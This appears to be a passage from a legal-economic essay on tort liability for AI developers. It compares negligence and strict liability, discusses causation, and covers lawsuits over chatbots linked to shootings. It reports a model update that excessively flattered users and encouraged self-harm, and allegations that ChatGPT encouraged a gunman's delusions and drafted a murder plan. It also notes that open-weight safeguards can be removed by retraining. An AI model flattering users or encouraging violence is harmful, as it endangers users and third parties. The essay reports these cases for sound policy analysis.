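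*The Domain of Torts*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that existing law already takes benefits into account, because the form of liability depends on whether the activity that caused the harm produced private or public benefits. If this is right, a court that considered the spillovers from a model would not be doing anything new.

Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, objects to liability for a different reason. He worries that a patchwork of state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, as Weil (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Liability*. Legal fees may well burden small firms more, but their expected damages are smaller because they have less to lose. In the example, a developer with 500 would never expect to pay more than 10.

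### How advocates of strict liability reply

In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, Weil points out that someone who blasts with dynamite must pay if the rubble hits a neighbor, however careful they were. The law treats blasting as abnormally dangerous because it is uncommon and creates large risks even with care. Weil wants similar treatment for frontier AI, and his wider proposal adds punitive damages. The Legal Priorities Project, a research group, has recommended strict liability for malicious use of open weights in particular, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

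Legislators could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities. This would exempt the programming tutor and the email tool, while a developer whose model could design new pathogens would still be strictly liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw the line clearly. If the ability to attack infrastructure without human help is abnormally dangerous, he asks, what about the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code? These abilities differ in how much risk they create, and negligence law already accounts for that. Drawing the line would be hard, but courts already have to decide which activities are dangerous enough for strict liability.

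Existing doctrine is a bigger obstacle for Weil. Courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users. They reason that selling a gun isn't dangerous in itself. A developer whose model someone misuses could make the same argument about releasing it.

The Restatement (Third) also excludes activities in common usage from strict liability. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models clearly isn't common, because it takes so much computing power. He sees the main issue as whether a high risk remains despite reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make Weil's first point harder to sustain. Shavell thinks the exclusion is a mistake anyway, because the effect of strict liability on one company's behavior doesn't depend on how many others do the same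 thing. Exempting common activities therefore gives up the benefit where it would arise most often.

Ramakrishnan also argues that as these capabilities spread, strict liability will become less attractive because it ignores the benefits of a release. Publishing another model with strong hacking abilities might then help a few more attackers but help defenders much more. This is possible, but if attackers already have similar models, defenders probably do too, so another release may add little benefit as well as little harm.

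Like Shavell, Weil would subsidize benefits to outsiders separately from liability. In a 2024 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, he suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the forms of AI development that produce them. In Shavell's example, each blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, so the blasting company should bear a net cost of $4,000 per job. Strict liability alone makes it bear $5,000, and a negligence rule makes it bear nothing if it is careful. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy makes it bear $4,000.

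Ramakrishnan's objection about particular capabilities still applies to general subsidies, which can also backfire when the developer is judgment-proof. Suppose a developer has assets of 5,000, and a release is worth 50 to it and 40 to everyone else. The release shouldn't happen, because the total benefit of 90 is less than 119.3. Without a subsidy, the developer declines because it expects to bear 84.7. With a subsidy of 40, it receives 90 and releases the model, at a loss to society of 44.7.

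### What a court or legislature would need to know

If developers can pay in full, whether negligence or strict liability is the better rule depends on how spillover benefits compare with the harm that remains after due care. In the example, that harm is 50, so with spillovers of 40 the developer should bear 10. Negligence comes closer to this than strict liability, because a developer who takes due care bears nothing under negligence and 50 under strict liability.

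Suppose there are many such releases, and that their value to their developers is spread evenly between 69.3 and 119.3. If each also has spillovers of 25, society loses as much from the good releases that strict liability blocks as from the bad ones that negligence permits. Negligence does better if the spillovers are larger than 25, and strict liability does better if they are smaller. To choose between the two rules, a legislature would therefore need to know only whether spillovers exceed half of the remaining harm, which is less than it would need to know to set a subsidy. Even this would be hard to judge for a new model, because the remaining harm depends on rare events and the spillovers may come from uses nobody has thought of yet.

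The choice also depends on how much potential victims can do to protect themselves. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm can lead both injurers and victims to the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. A hospital that expects full compensation for cyberattacks, for example, has less reason to limit what it connects to the internet. In his 2018 article, Shavell argues that injurers' behavior usually matters more, partly because people try to avoid physical injury regardless of the compensation they would receive. He makes an exception for harm that falls mainly on property, which would include the harm from many cyberattacks.

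A legislature that weighed benefits and harms but ignored developers' assets could choose the wrong liability rule. In the example, if there are no spillovers, strict liability is the right rule for a solvent developer, but negligence gives a better result for a developer with 5,000 in assets. A developer with 500 in assets will release the model under either rule if the model is worth more than 10 to it.

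## What happens when the attacker cannot be found or the harm cannot be traced to a model?

A developer with too little money to pay for the harm from misuse is judgment-proof. A developer with enough money can also avoid paying if nobody sues it in time or the victims can't prove their case. In the running example, the two have the same effect. Suppose a developer can pay for the whole harm of 10,000 (in millions of dollars, as before), but victims have only a 20% chance of winning a judgment against it. The developer then expects to pay 2,000 for each harm its model causes. Under strict liability, it takes no care, just like a developer with assets of 2,000 that is sure to lose in court.

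Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that limited assets and a chance of escaping liability have different effects when care makes harm smaller instead of less likely. Limited assets cap what the developer pays, while a chance of escape reduces every expected payment by the same proportion. In the version of the example where care reduces the harm, a strictly liable developer with assets of 5,000 took no care. A solvent developer with a 50% chance of escape would spend 34.7 on care, because every reduction in the harm also reduces what it expects to pay.

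Even a small chance of escaping judgment can lead a developer with limited assets to take no care. In the same version, a developer with 6,000 spends 69.3 on care, the best level, if it is sure to lose in court. Its care and expected damages then total 119.3, while taking no care would cost it 120. If the chance of judgment falls to 90%, taking no care costs it 108 and its best alternative costs about 114, so it spends nothing on care. A solvent developer with the same chance of escape would still spend 64.

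In the original version, where care makes harm less likely, a solvent developer under strict liability takes some care only if the chance of judgment exceeds 25%. Under negligence, it takes due care if the chance is at least about 37%, because its expected payment per harm is then at least 3,679, which makes complying cheaper than taking less care. At 20%, it would not comply, because due care costs 69.3 and the expected damages from being careless are only 40. A developer with assets of 5,000 would comply only if the chance of judgment were at least about 74%.

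Negligence again has this advantage only if careless developers must also pay for harm that due care would not have prevented. If they pay only for the harm their carelessness caused, a developer that may escape judgment takes the same care under negligence as under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove that this holds even when care reduces only the size of the harm. In that case, negligence would still have an advantage if the problem were the developer's limited assets instead.

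### When the attacker cannot pay

The attacker is also liable, and is usually far more to blame than the developer, but victims can seldom collect much from him. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, one victim's widow sued both OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the accused gunman, according to EIN Presswire's *Lawsuit* (2026). The accused gunman, a student who now faces the death penalty, is unlikely to be able to pay. Someone who runs a large cyberattack may live abroad under a false name. In such cases, the developer is the only defendant with money.

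An attacker's disappearance can reduce what the developer expects to pay, though it doesn't excuse the developer. Victims lose the attacker's testimony and computer, which are the best evidence of how the attack happened. Some courts also divide damages according to fault. If a court put 80% of the fault on the missing attacker and made the developer pay only the rest, a solvent developer would expect to pay 2,000 per harm, the same as with a 20% chance of judgment. Other courts avoid this problem by letting victims collect the whole sum from any liable defendant.

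### Tracing the harm to a model

A victim must first find out that the attacker used a model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login details. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Victims who do learn this may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, or may find out after the deadline for suing.

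The victim must then identify the model. A developer that hosts its model may have logs of the attacker's requests, but a downloaded copy may leave no such record. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a perverse reason to release models for download, the riskier form of release. Developers that host their models have a similar reason to keep poor records. If a solvent developer under a negligence rule could cut the chance of a judgment against it from 40% to 20% by keeping fewer logs, it would stop taking due care, and its expected cost would fall from 69.3 to 40.

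Courts can reduce developers' temptation to keep no logs by shifting the burden of proof. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would also have been a witness. The California Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths. A court could treat a developer that kept no logs the same way, though victims would still need some evidence pointing to its model.

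Finally, the victim must show that the model made a difference. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a criminal who builds a computer worm with a model and could not have built it otherwise. The victim's claim is much weaker if the criminal could have found the same help through a search engine. In the example, p(x) counts only attacks that would not have happened without the release, so the developer should not pay for the others. But a court can't observe what the attacker would have done without the model, and it may wrongly excuse the developer by concluding that the attack would have happened anyway.

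Causation is harder to prove when several developers release equally capable models, because each can say that the attacker would have used another developer's model. Each may be right, even though the attack would not have happened if none of them had released a model.

### Duty and the criminal's own act

A victim who can trace the attack must also show that the developer owed a duty. Section 7 of the Restatement (Third) states the general duty of reasonable care, and section 19 adds that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably enables someone else's misconduct. But according to the commentary that Ramakrishnan quotes, judges can reject claims about ordinary commercial conduct on public policy grounds, as they have in cases against car dealers.

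The developer can also argue that the attacker's crime broke the causal link, but section 449 of the older Restatement (Second) limits this defense. If the defendant's conduct was negligent because a crime was likely, the crime does not excuse the defendant. A developer that carelessly ignored the risk from hackers therefore can't escape liability by arguing that a hacker did the damage.

In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against a thief using it to kill people. Ramakrishnan cites the case in discussing a developer that lets someone steal its model. Deliberately publishing a model seems worse than failing to secure it. But a general-purpose model has many more legitimate uses than anthrax, and a court would probably give that considerable weight.

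According to van der Merwe and colleagues, modern courts tend to excuse the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. That should help victims, because AI researchers and developers have warned of serious misuse. But judges sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. They also sometimes limit liability because it would be enormous, which matters most for the largest attacks.

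A victim with a valid claim has to show that the attacker used a model, which model it was, and that it made a difference. The victim also has to persuade the court that the developer owed a duty and that the attacker's crime does not relieve the developer of liability. If the victim had a 72% chance of success on each of these five points, and the points were independent, the chance of succeeding on all of them would be 19%. In practice, a single legal ruling can affect many victims. If a state's highest court held that developers owe no duty to victims of misuse, every such claim in that state would fail.

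### The comparison with guns

American courts have long heard disputes over whether companies should pay for crimes that others commit with their products. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have explicitly protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because the courts thought it would be socially undesirable or hard to administer. Other states have taken quite different approaches to mass shootings.

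The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over harm from the criminal misuse of guns. Its exceptions include suits over defective guns and suits against sellers who supply someone they should know is likely to misuse the gun. A company can also be liable if it knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation is a proximate cause of the harm.

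Mexico relied on the last exception in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), claiming that American gun makers had aided and abetted dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. Justice Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified any specific illegal sales that the makers had helped with. Knowing that some dealers broke the law and failing to stop them was not enough to make the makers liable.

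The decision does not settle ordinary negligence claims against AI developers. The Act covers only firearms, ammunition and their parts, and it required Mexico to prove something much closer to deliberate participation than to carelessness. But the decision shows what would happen if Congress gave AI developers similar protection. A developer that carelessly released a dangerous model, without knowingly breaking any law, would have almost no chance of facing judgment. In the example, liability would then give even the richest developer no financial reason to take care.

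The analogy to gun makers also depends on how the developer releases its model. A gun maker can't watch what its customers do or disable a gun after selling it, and a developer that publishes its weights is in a similar position. The argument that the seller could do nothing about the crime is much weaker for hosted models, because the developer can monitor use and cut off access.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and violence

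Several lawsuits filed in 2025 and 2026 raise these questions about ChatGPT, a hosted service. They concern shootings and murders with a few victims each, so OpenAI could presumably pay the damages, and the main question is whether the plaintiffs can win.

The family of a man killed in the Florida State shooting sued in May 2026 for wrongful death, gross negligence, products liability and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT advised the gunman on how to use his weapons and when the campus would be busiest, as Gold (2026) reported in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*. The accused man has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged harmful or illegal activity.

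OpenAI's reply is, in effect, that the model made no difference. This argument seems fairly strong for facts such as when a campus is busy, but it is weaker against the family's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, since a search engine would not have spent months in conversation with him. OpenAI also argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI asked the court in late November 2026 to dismiss amended versions of several suits over the shooting.

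The lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, rely mainly on what OpenAI knew. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people there, six of them at a school, and then herself. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account for planning gun violence about eight months earlier. They also claim that a safety team recommended telling the police but the company's leaders refused (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another.

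By November there were 41 suits, including suits by the province and the school district. OpenAI asked the court that month to dismiss them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that OpenAI had no duty to alert the police. One plaintiff had invoked a California rule that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also said none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

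OpenAI had earlier asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, arguing that the witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province answered that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, was in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Infobae reported that the judge would hear the dispute over location on December 17.

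If the plaintiffs win because OpenAI had flagged the account, other developers will have a reason to act on such warnings, but they may also have a reason to look for fewer of them. Ramakrishnan describes a similar problem with safety testing, which can show that a company acted reasonably but can also give victims proof that it knew of a danger. A court could avoid discouraging developers from looking by asking what a reasonable developer would have noticed, not only what the defendant did.

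Another suit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a personalized plan to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

Suits over violence against others differ from the better-known suits over suicide. Ayanian describes two of the suicide suits in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, brought by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine and 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. In a suicide case, the victim is the user, so the family may have the conversations on the user's devices, and the death doesn't involve a third party's crime. When a user harms someone else, the victim may have had nothing to do with the developer and must also overcome the rules on third-party crime.

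In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the federal suit as a duplicate, but he refused in April 2026, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death by encouraging harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's by encouraging self-harm. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI owed either of them a duty or caused either death.

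### Relaxing the proof of causation

Weil argues that victims of AI will struggle to prove that a developer's carelessness caused their injuries, and he treats this as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof required in negligence cases. If a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reasoning that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

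Judges are most willing to do this when the defendant was clearly at fault. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain didn't try to rescue him. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the sailor, but the court made the company pay full damages. Ramakrishnan thinks judges might be stricter about causation under strict liability, where victims don't have to prove fault, though he calls this speculative. If he's right, negligence has another advantage. In the example, suppose proof of carelessness raised the chance of judgment from 20% to 40%. A solvent developer would then take due care under negligence but none under strict liability.

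Courts have also held companies liable without knowing which of them caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies made to the same formula, could not identify the company that had made their mothers' pills. California's highest court allowed each company to be held liable for a share of the damages equal to its market share.

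Market-share liability would work badly for AI models if the shares ignored differences in care. Suppose five developers have equal market shares, each attack causes 10,000 in harm, and victims can never tell which model an attacker used. Each developer pays 2,000 for every attack, whichever of the five models was used. If one developer prevents an attack with its own model, it saves only 2,000, because the others would have paid the rest. None of the five therefore takes any care. DES was the same drug whoever made it, so a company's sales were a reasonable measure of the risk it had created. But two AI models with equally many users can differ greatly in how easy they are to misuse.

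A court could instead divide the damages according to how likely each model is to have been the one used, given its capabilities and safeguards. A developer that took more care would pay a smaller share of every judgment. If the court estimated these probabilities correctly, each developer would pay, on average, for the harm its own model caused. But the court would have to determine how much care every developer had taken, and one of the main advantages of strict liability is that courts don't have to do this.

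Dividing damages in this way also helps when developers have limited assets. Suppose each of the five developers has 5,000. If victims could always identify the right model, each developer would spend 34.7 on care under strict liability, because it could pay only half of any judgment. If the court divides damages by probability, each spends 69.3. Even a developer that took no care while the other four took the best level would owe half of the 10,000 judgment, which it could just pay.

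Under the ordinary standard of proof, a developer never pays if the evidence in each case shows only a 20% chance that its model was responsible, because no victim can show that it was more likely than not. Stremitzer and Tabbach's proportional approach, applied to this uncertainty, would make the developer pay 2,000 in each case. On average, it would pay in five cases for every one it had caused, for a total of 10,000. Some people will find it unfair to make a company pay for harm it probably didn't cause, even if the payments are right on average. The approach also can't help victims who never discover that an attacker used AI.

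### Multiplying damages

Courts can also increase the damages in the cases that victims win. If victims win only one case in five, the court awards five times the harm. In the example, the award becomes 50,000, and a 20% chance of paying it brings the expected payment per harm back to 10,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe punitive damages as the typical solution when injurers may escape judgment.

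But the developer must be able to pay the larger award. A developer with assets of 10,000 ($10 billion) already loses everything if it pays for the harm once, so multiplying the award by five does not increase its loss. Under strict liability, the multiplier fully restores the developer's incentive to take care only if its assets reach 50,000 ($50 billion).

| Developer's assets | Expected payment per harm, ordinary damages | Expected payment per harm, fivefold damages | Care under strict liability, fivefold damages | Care under negligence, fivefold damages |
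|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 23.5 | 69.3 |
| 30,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 43.8 | 69.3 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

Under negligence, assets of about 18,400 are enough if careless developers must pay for all the harm, though that is still nearly twice the harm.

Existing law would make this kind of multiplier hard to use. The Restatement (Second) reserves punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to other people's rights. A developer that was slightly careless, or one that was careful but strictly liable, would not qualify, even though it might be just as likely to escape judgment. (Weil wants punitive damages for a different reason, to make developers count harms too large to insure.)

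The court would also have to know how often developers escape judgment, but cases that never reach court leave little evidence. If it multiplied damages by five when the true chance of judgment was 40%, a strictly liable developer with assets of 50,000 would expect to pay 20,000 per harm. It would spend 104 on care instead of 69.3 and forgo any release worth less than 154 to it. The same mistake would matter less under negligence, because a developer that took due care would owe nothing whatever the multiplier.

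## What can liability change once the weights are public?

In the example so far, every dollar of care reduces the whole risk of misuse. This roughly fits a hosted model, because the developer can keep taking precautions as long as people use it. A developer that publishes a model's weights must take nearly all its precautions before release, and other people can undo some of them afterwards.

### What the releaser gives up

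Once copies of a model run on other people's computers, the developer can no longer watch for abuse or block users. It can release a filter for dangerous requests along with the weights, but an attacker can run the model without it.

The developer also loses the power to correct its mistakes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but an attacker has every reason to keep the old one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in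 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the fix works only if people choose to adopt it.

A developer can't recall copies of a model once it has released the weights. If it takes down the official download, the model becomes harder to find, but people can still use and share the copies they have. When the risks are unclear, a developer therefore has good reason to host the model first, since it can still publish the weights later.

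The threat of damages can still make a developer think before it publishes a model's weights. But once the weights are public, that threat can't make the developer stop an attack in progress, as it might with a hosted model.

### How well the remaining precautions last

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. According to Casper and colleagues, several research groups have used filtering to greatly reduce models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One method, which O'Brien and others published in 2025, used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. But Wallace and others found that one form of filtering did not work on gpt-oss.

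Filtering seems to last best when it removes a whole field of science. It works less well for narrow topics, or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody knows yet how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Developers can also train safeguards into the model that are meant to survive modification. But Casper and colleagues say that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. That would still stop some attackers, but once one person has removed the safeguards and shared the result, nobody else has to repeat the work. People have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

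Tse and colleagues argue that the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so they have an interest in the question. The protection these requirements provide is likely to weaken with time. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

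A developer can test how dangerous its model becomes after someone tampers with it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This evidence is useful, but it comes from the developer itself. The same report lists how well safeguards for open weights work in practice as a key gap in the evidence. Earlier studies used such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which provides a set of standard tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Ramakrishnan adds that people may discover the best ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities only after its release.

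Staged release may be the most durable precaution. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic gave one powerful model to a limited group, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. A developer could do the same before publishing a model's weights. If the early users fix flaws in their own software, those fixes remain even if someone later modifies the model.

### Open weights in the example

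Suppose that precautions before publication can affect only a fifth of the risk. The probability of harm is then

p(x) = 0.02·(0.2·exp(−x/50) + 0.8),

and the total cost to society, still in millions of dollars, is x + 40·exp(−x/50) + 160. The first dollar of care reduces expected harm by only 80 cents, so the best level of care is zero and expected harm stays at 200. (In reality, a few cheap precautions would surely be worth taking.)

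Careful hosting of the same model would cost society 119.3, which is 80.7 less than publishing it. Publishing is therefore better only if openness adds more than 80.7 in benefits.

A negligence rule that applied only to safeguards would not discourage publication. Under Hand's formula, the developer doesn't need to spend anything on safeguards, because they cost more than the harm they prevent, so it owes nothing when an attack happens. It would publish even if the release were worth only 1 to it and nothing to anyone else. A strictly liable developer that could pay in full would expect to pay 200, so it would publish only if the release were worth more than that to it.

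The result depends on the share of the risk that safeguards can affect. If that share is more than a quarter, some care is worthwhile. If it is half, the best level of care is 34.7, which reduces expected harm to 150. A developer with assets of 5,000 would then spend nothing under strict liability but take due care under negligence. Better safeguards would therefore also make negligence law more effective.

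Testing can be valuable even when safeguards are not, because it can change the decision to publish. Suppose half of all such models carry a 4% risk and the other half carry none, so the average is still 2%. Each release brings total benefits of 150. Without a test, no model is worth publishing, because the expected harm is 200. With a reliable test that costs 5, developers can publish only the safe models, for an average gain of 70 per model tested. A court that asked only whether testing made a model safer would miss this benefit.

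### Can publication itself be negligent?

Courts' reluctance to rule on whole activities may matter less here, because a victim could simply argue that the developer should have hosted the model rather than released its weights, which makes hosting look like an ordinary precaution. In the example, careful hosting costs the developer 69.3 and reduces expected harm by 150. Under Hand's formula, the developer should therefore host the model carefully unless doing so would sacrifice more than 80.7 in benefits.

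Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law can apply to a developer's choice of how to release a model. A jury is more likely to find a developer negligent if the developer chose the riskier form of release without an adequate reason. He also argues that a developer could be negligent in giving a useful but dangerous model to a private party that plainly can't be trusted with it. Publication gives the model to everyone, including such people. Still, a court might think it worse to give a dangerous model to someone known to be untrustworthy than to release it to millions of strangers.

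To decide whether a developer had an adequate reason, a court would have to weigh the benefits of openness. Tse and colleagues list many of them. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, organizations can process sensitive data on their own premises, and people can adapt a model to languages that commercial developers neglect. Gomes stresses the benefits to poorer countries, citing a 2024 finding that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with specialized AI chips. In other countries, open weights are one of the few ways to have AI that doesn't depend on foreign providers.

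The court should count only benefits that a hosted model would not provide. A student who uses a model to improve an essay gains little from having the weights, but a researcher studying the model's inner workings may need them. The court should also count only the harm that the release adds beyond that from models already available. Ball (2025) wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the risks they added, but that this could change with the next generation.

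Juries may find it difficult to weigh a model's harms against its benefits. After a $10 billion attack, they would see the victims in court but not the many people who had each gained a little from the model. Judges could also err in developers' favor by rejecting such claims before a jury heard them, as they often have with claims against sellers of cars and guns.

A victim might do better with a narrower claim, for example that the developer published the weights without testing the model's resistance to tampering, or gave defenders no time to prepare. The court could then find negligence without deciding whether the model should have been public. But the victim would also have to show that the missing step would have prevented the attack, for example because bad test results would have led the developer to withhold the weights.

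Even if courts judged publication correctly, the effect would depend on the developer's assets. Suppose a court found publication negligent and awarded damages for all the harm. A developer that could pay in full would expect to pay 200 if it published, compared with 69.3 for careful hosting, so it would publish only if publication were worth at least 130.7 more than hosting. A developer with assets of 5,000 would expect to pay only 100, so publication would need to be worth only 30.7 more. A developer with 500 would publish for any gain. If the court subtracted the harm that careful hosting would have caused, the developer with 5,000 would expect to pay 75 for publishing, only 5.7 more than careful hosting would cost it.

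### Does giving the weights away protect the developer?

Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the large public benefits openness may bring don't remove the usual reasons for requiring due care. People who assume that a developer can't be liable for something it gives away are relying, he says, on charitable immunity, a discredited theory that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do.

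Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, makes a similar argument about ordinary open-source software, which he compares to donated food and blood. Under the common law, a donor's charitable motive does not affect its liability. Legislatures have since given donors limited protection, and Choi wants the law to treat donated code the same way. Few legal scholars have argued for extending liability to open-source developers, and Choi cites a review of the software liability literature that found no article in favor of doing so.

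Choi seems right that generosity alone is no defense. But tainted food harms the people who eat it, while a misused model may work exactly as its developer intended and harm someone other than its user. Even if his argument is accepted, a victim of misuse must still prove duty, breach and causation. A court can consider the public benefits of a release when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

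Products liability is less likely to apply to model weights released for free. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product, but the developer hosted that chatbot as a business. Ramakrishnan thinks products liability almost certainly does not cover publishing weights without a commercial motive. It is less clear whether it covers a company that gives away a model to increase demand for something it sells.

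Products liability also applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If courts extended it to all free releases, a hobbyist who put someone else's model into a free app could be liable for the model's defects. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue more generally that treating every form of AI as a product would often be unworkable. Ordinary negligence law already covers free releases, unless a court decides on policy grounds that the developer owed no duty.

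Developers often publish weights under a license that disclaims warranties and limits the developer's liability. Choi explains that since the mid-1990s, courts have mostly enforced such terms for software, particularly when the loss is purely economic. A user who accepts the license may therefore have no claim. But a hospital that loses its records in an attack using the model never agreed to the license, so the license doesn't affect its right to sue.

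License terms that forbid misuse don't achieve much either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the license explicitly prohibited it. A developer could cite such a term as evidence of care, but a court might reasonably ask how the developer expected to enforce it.

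The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, treats software as a product, so victims of a defect don't have to prove fault. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to avoid hampering innovation or research.

This exemption may not cover a company that publishes weights as part of its business. Özcan and colleagues note that many supposedly open models come without their training data or full code, so it is also debatable whether they count as open-source software. The exemption applies only to this directive, so victims can still sue for negligence under national law.

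The European Commission also proposed, but later withdrew, an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. *How Should AI Liability Work*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, mentions this withdrawal and claims that the EU's software liability rules don't apply to any AI systems. That claim seems inconsistent with the product liability directive, since AI systems are software.

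### Modifiers, anonymous releasers and foreign developers

Someone who modifies a model may be liable instead of its original developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He thinks the university may be liable but that the developer should not be, unless it had reason to suspect the university would be careless. Courts have similarly hesitated to hold the maker of a sound component strictly liable when another company builds it into a defective product.

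The developer's position is weaker if someone deliberately strips out the safeguards, because it knows that some people will try this and can hardly call the result unforeseeable. The person who removes them may be more to blame, but often has few assets. Tse and colleagues point out that someone can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, by retraining it on ordinary, harmless data, and may not notice.

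Regulators may overlook small modifications. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes observes that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to meet any such threshold.

Victims can't sue a releaser they can't identify. Choi describes how pseudonymous users spent about three years taking over XZ Utils, a free compression tool found on almost every Linux computer. One of them, known as JiaT75, won the trust of its only maintainer, while others pressed him to hand over control. In February 2024, JiaT75 added a hidden backdoor, which another volunteer noticed by chance before it spread widely. Security researchers suspect that JiaT75 was an invented persona. Someone could also use an invented persona to publish a dangerous version of a model, and would have no reason to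 fear damages.

A foreign developer may be well known and rich but have few assets that victims can reach. Suppose it owns 20,000, but only 300 is in countries that would enforce a judgment against it. If it cares only about money, it will behave like a developer that owns only 300. A company with many customers in the victims' country has more to lose there, though it could limit its exposure by keeping its assets elsewhere.

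Liability at home may also prevent less harm if foreign developers publish similar models. Suppose there is a 60% chance that one of them would soon publish an equivalent model. A domestic developer that withholds its model then prevents only 80 of the 200 in expected harm, though it also deprives society of only 40% of the benefits.

Gomes warns that restrictions on open models could drive users to offshore providers and unsupervised tools. He cites chip smuggling and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans, but not that developer liability would have the same effect. A liable developer could still offer hosted access, which would satisfy many users who might otherwise go abroad.

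### Should open releases have a liability shield?

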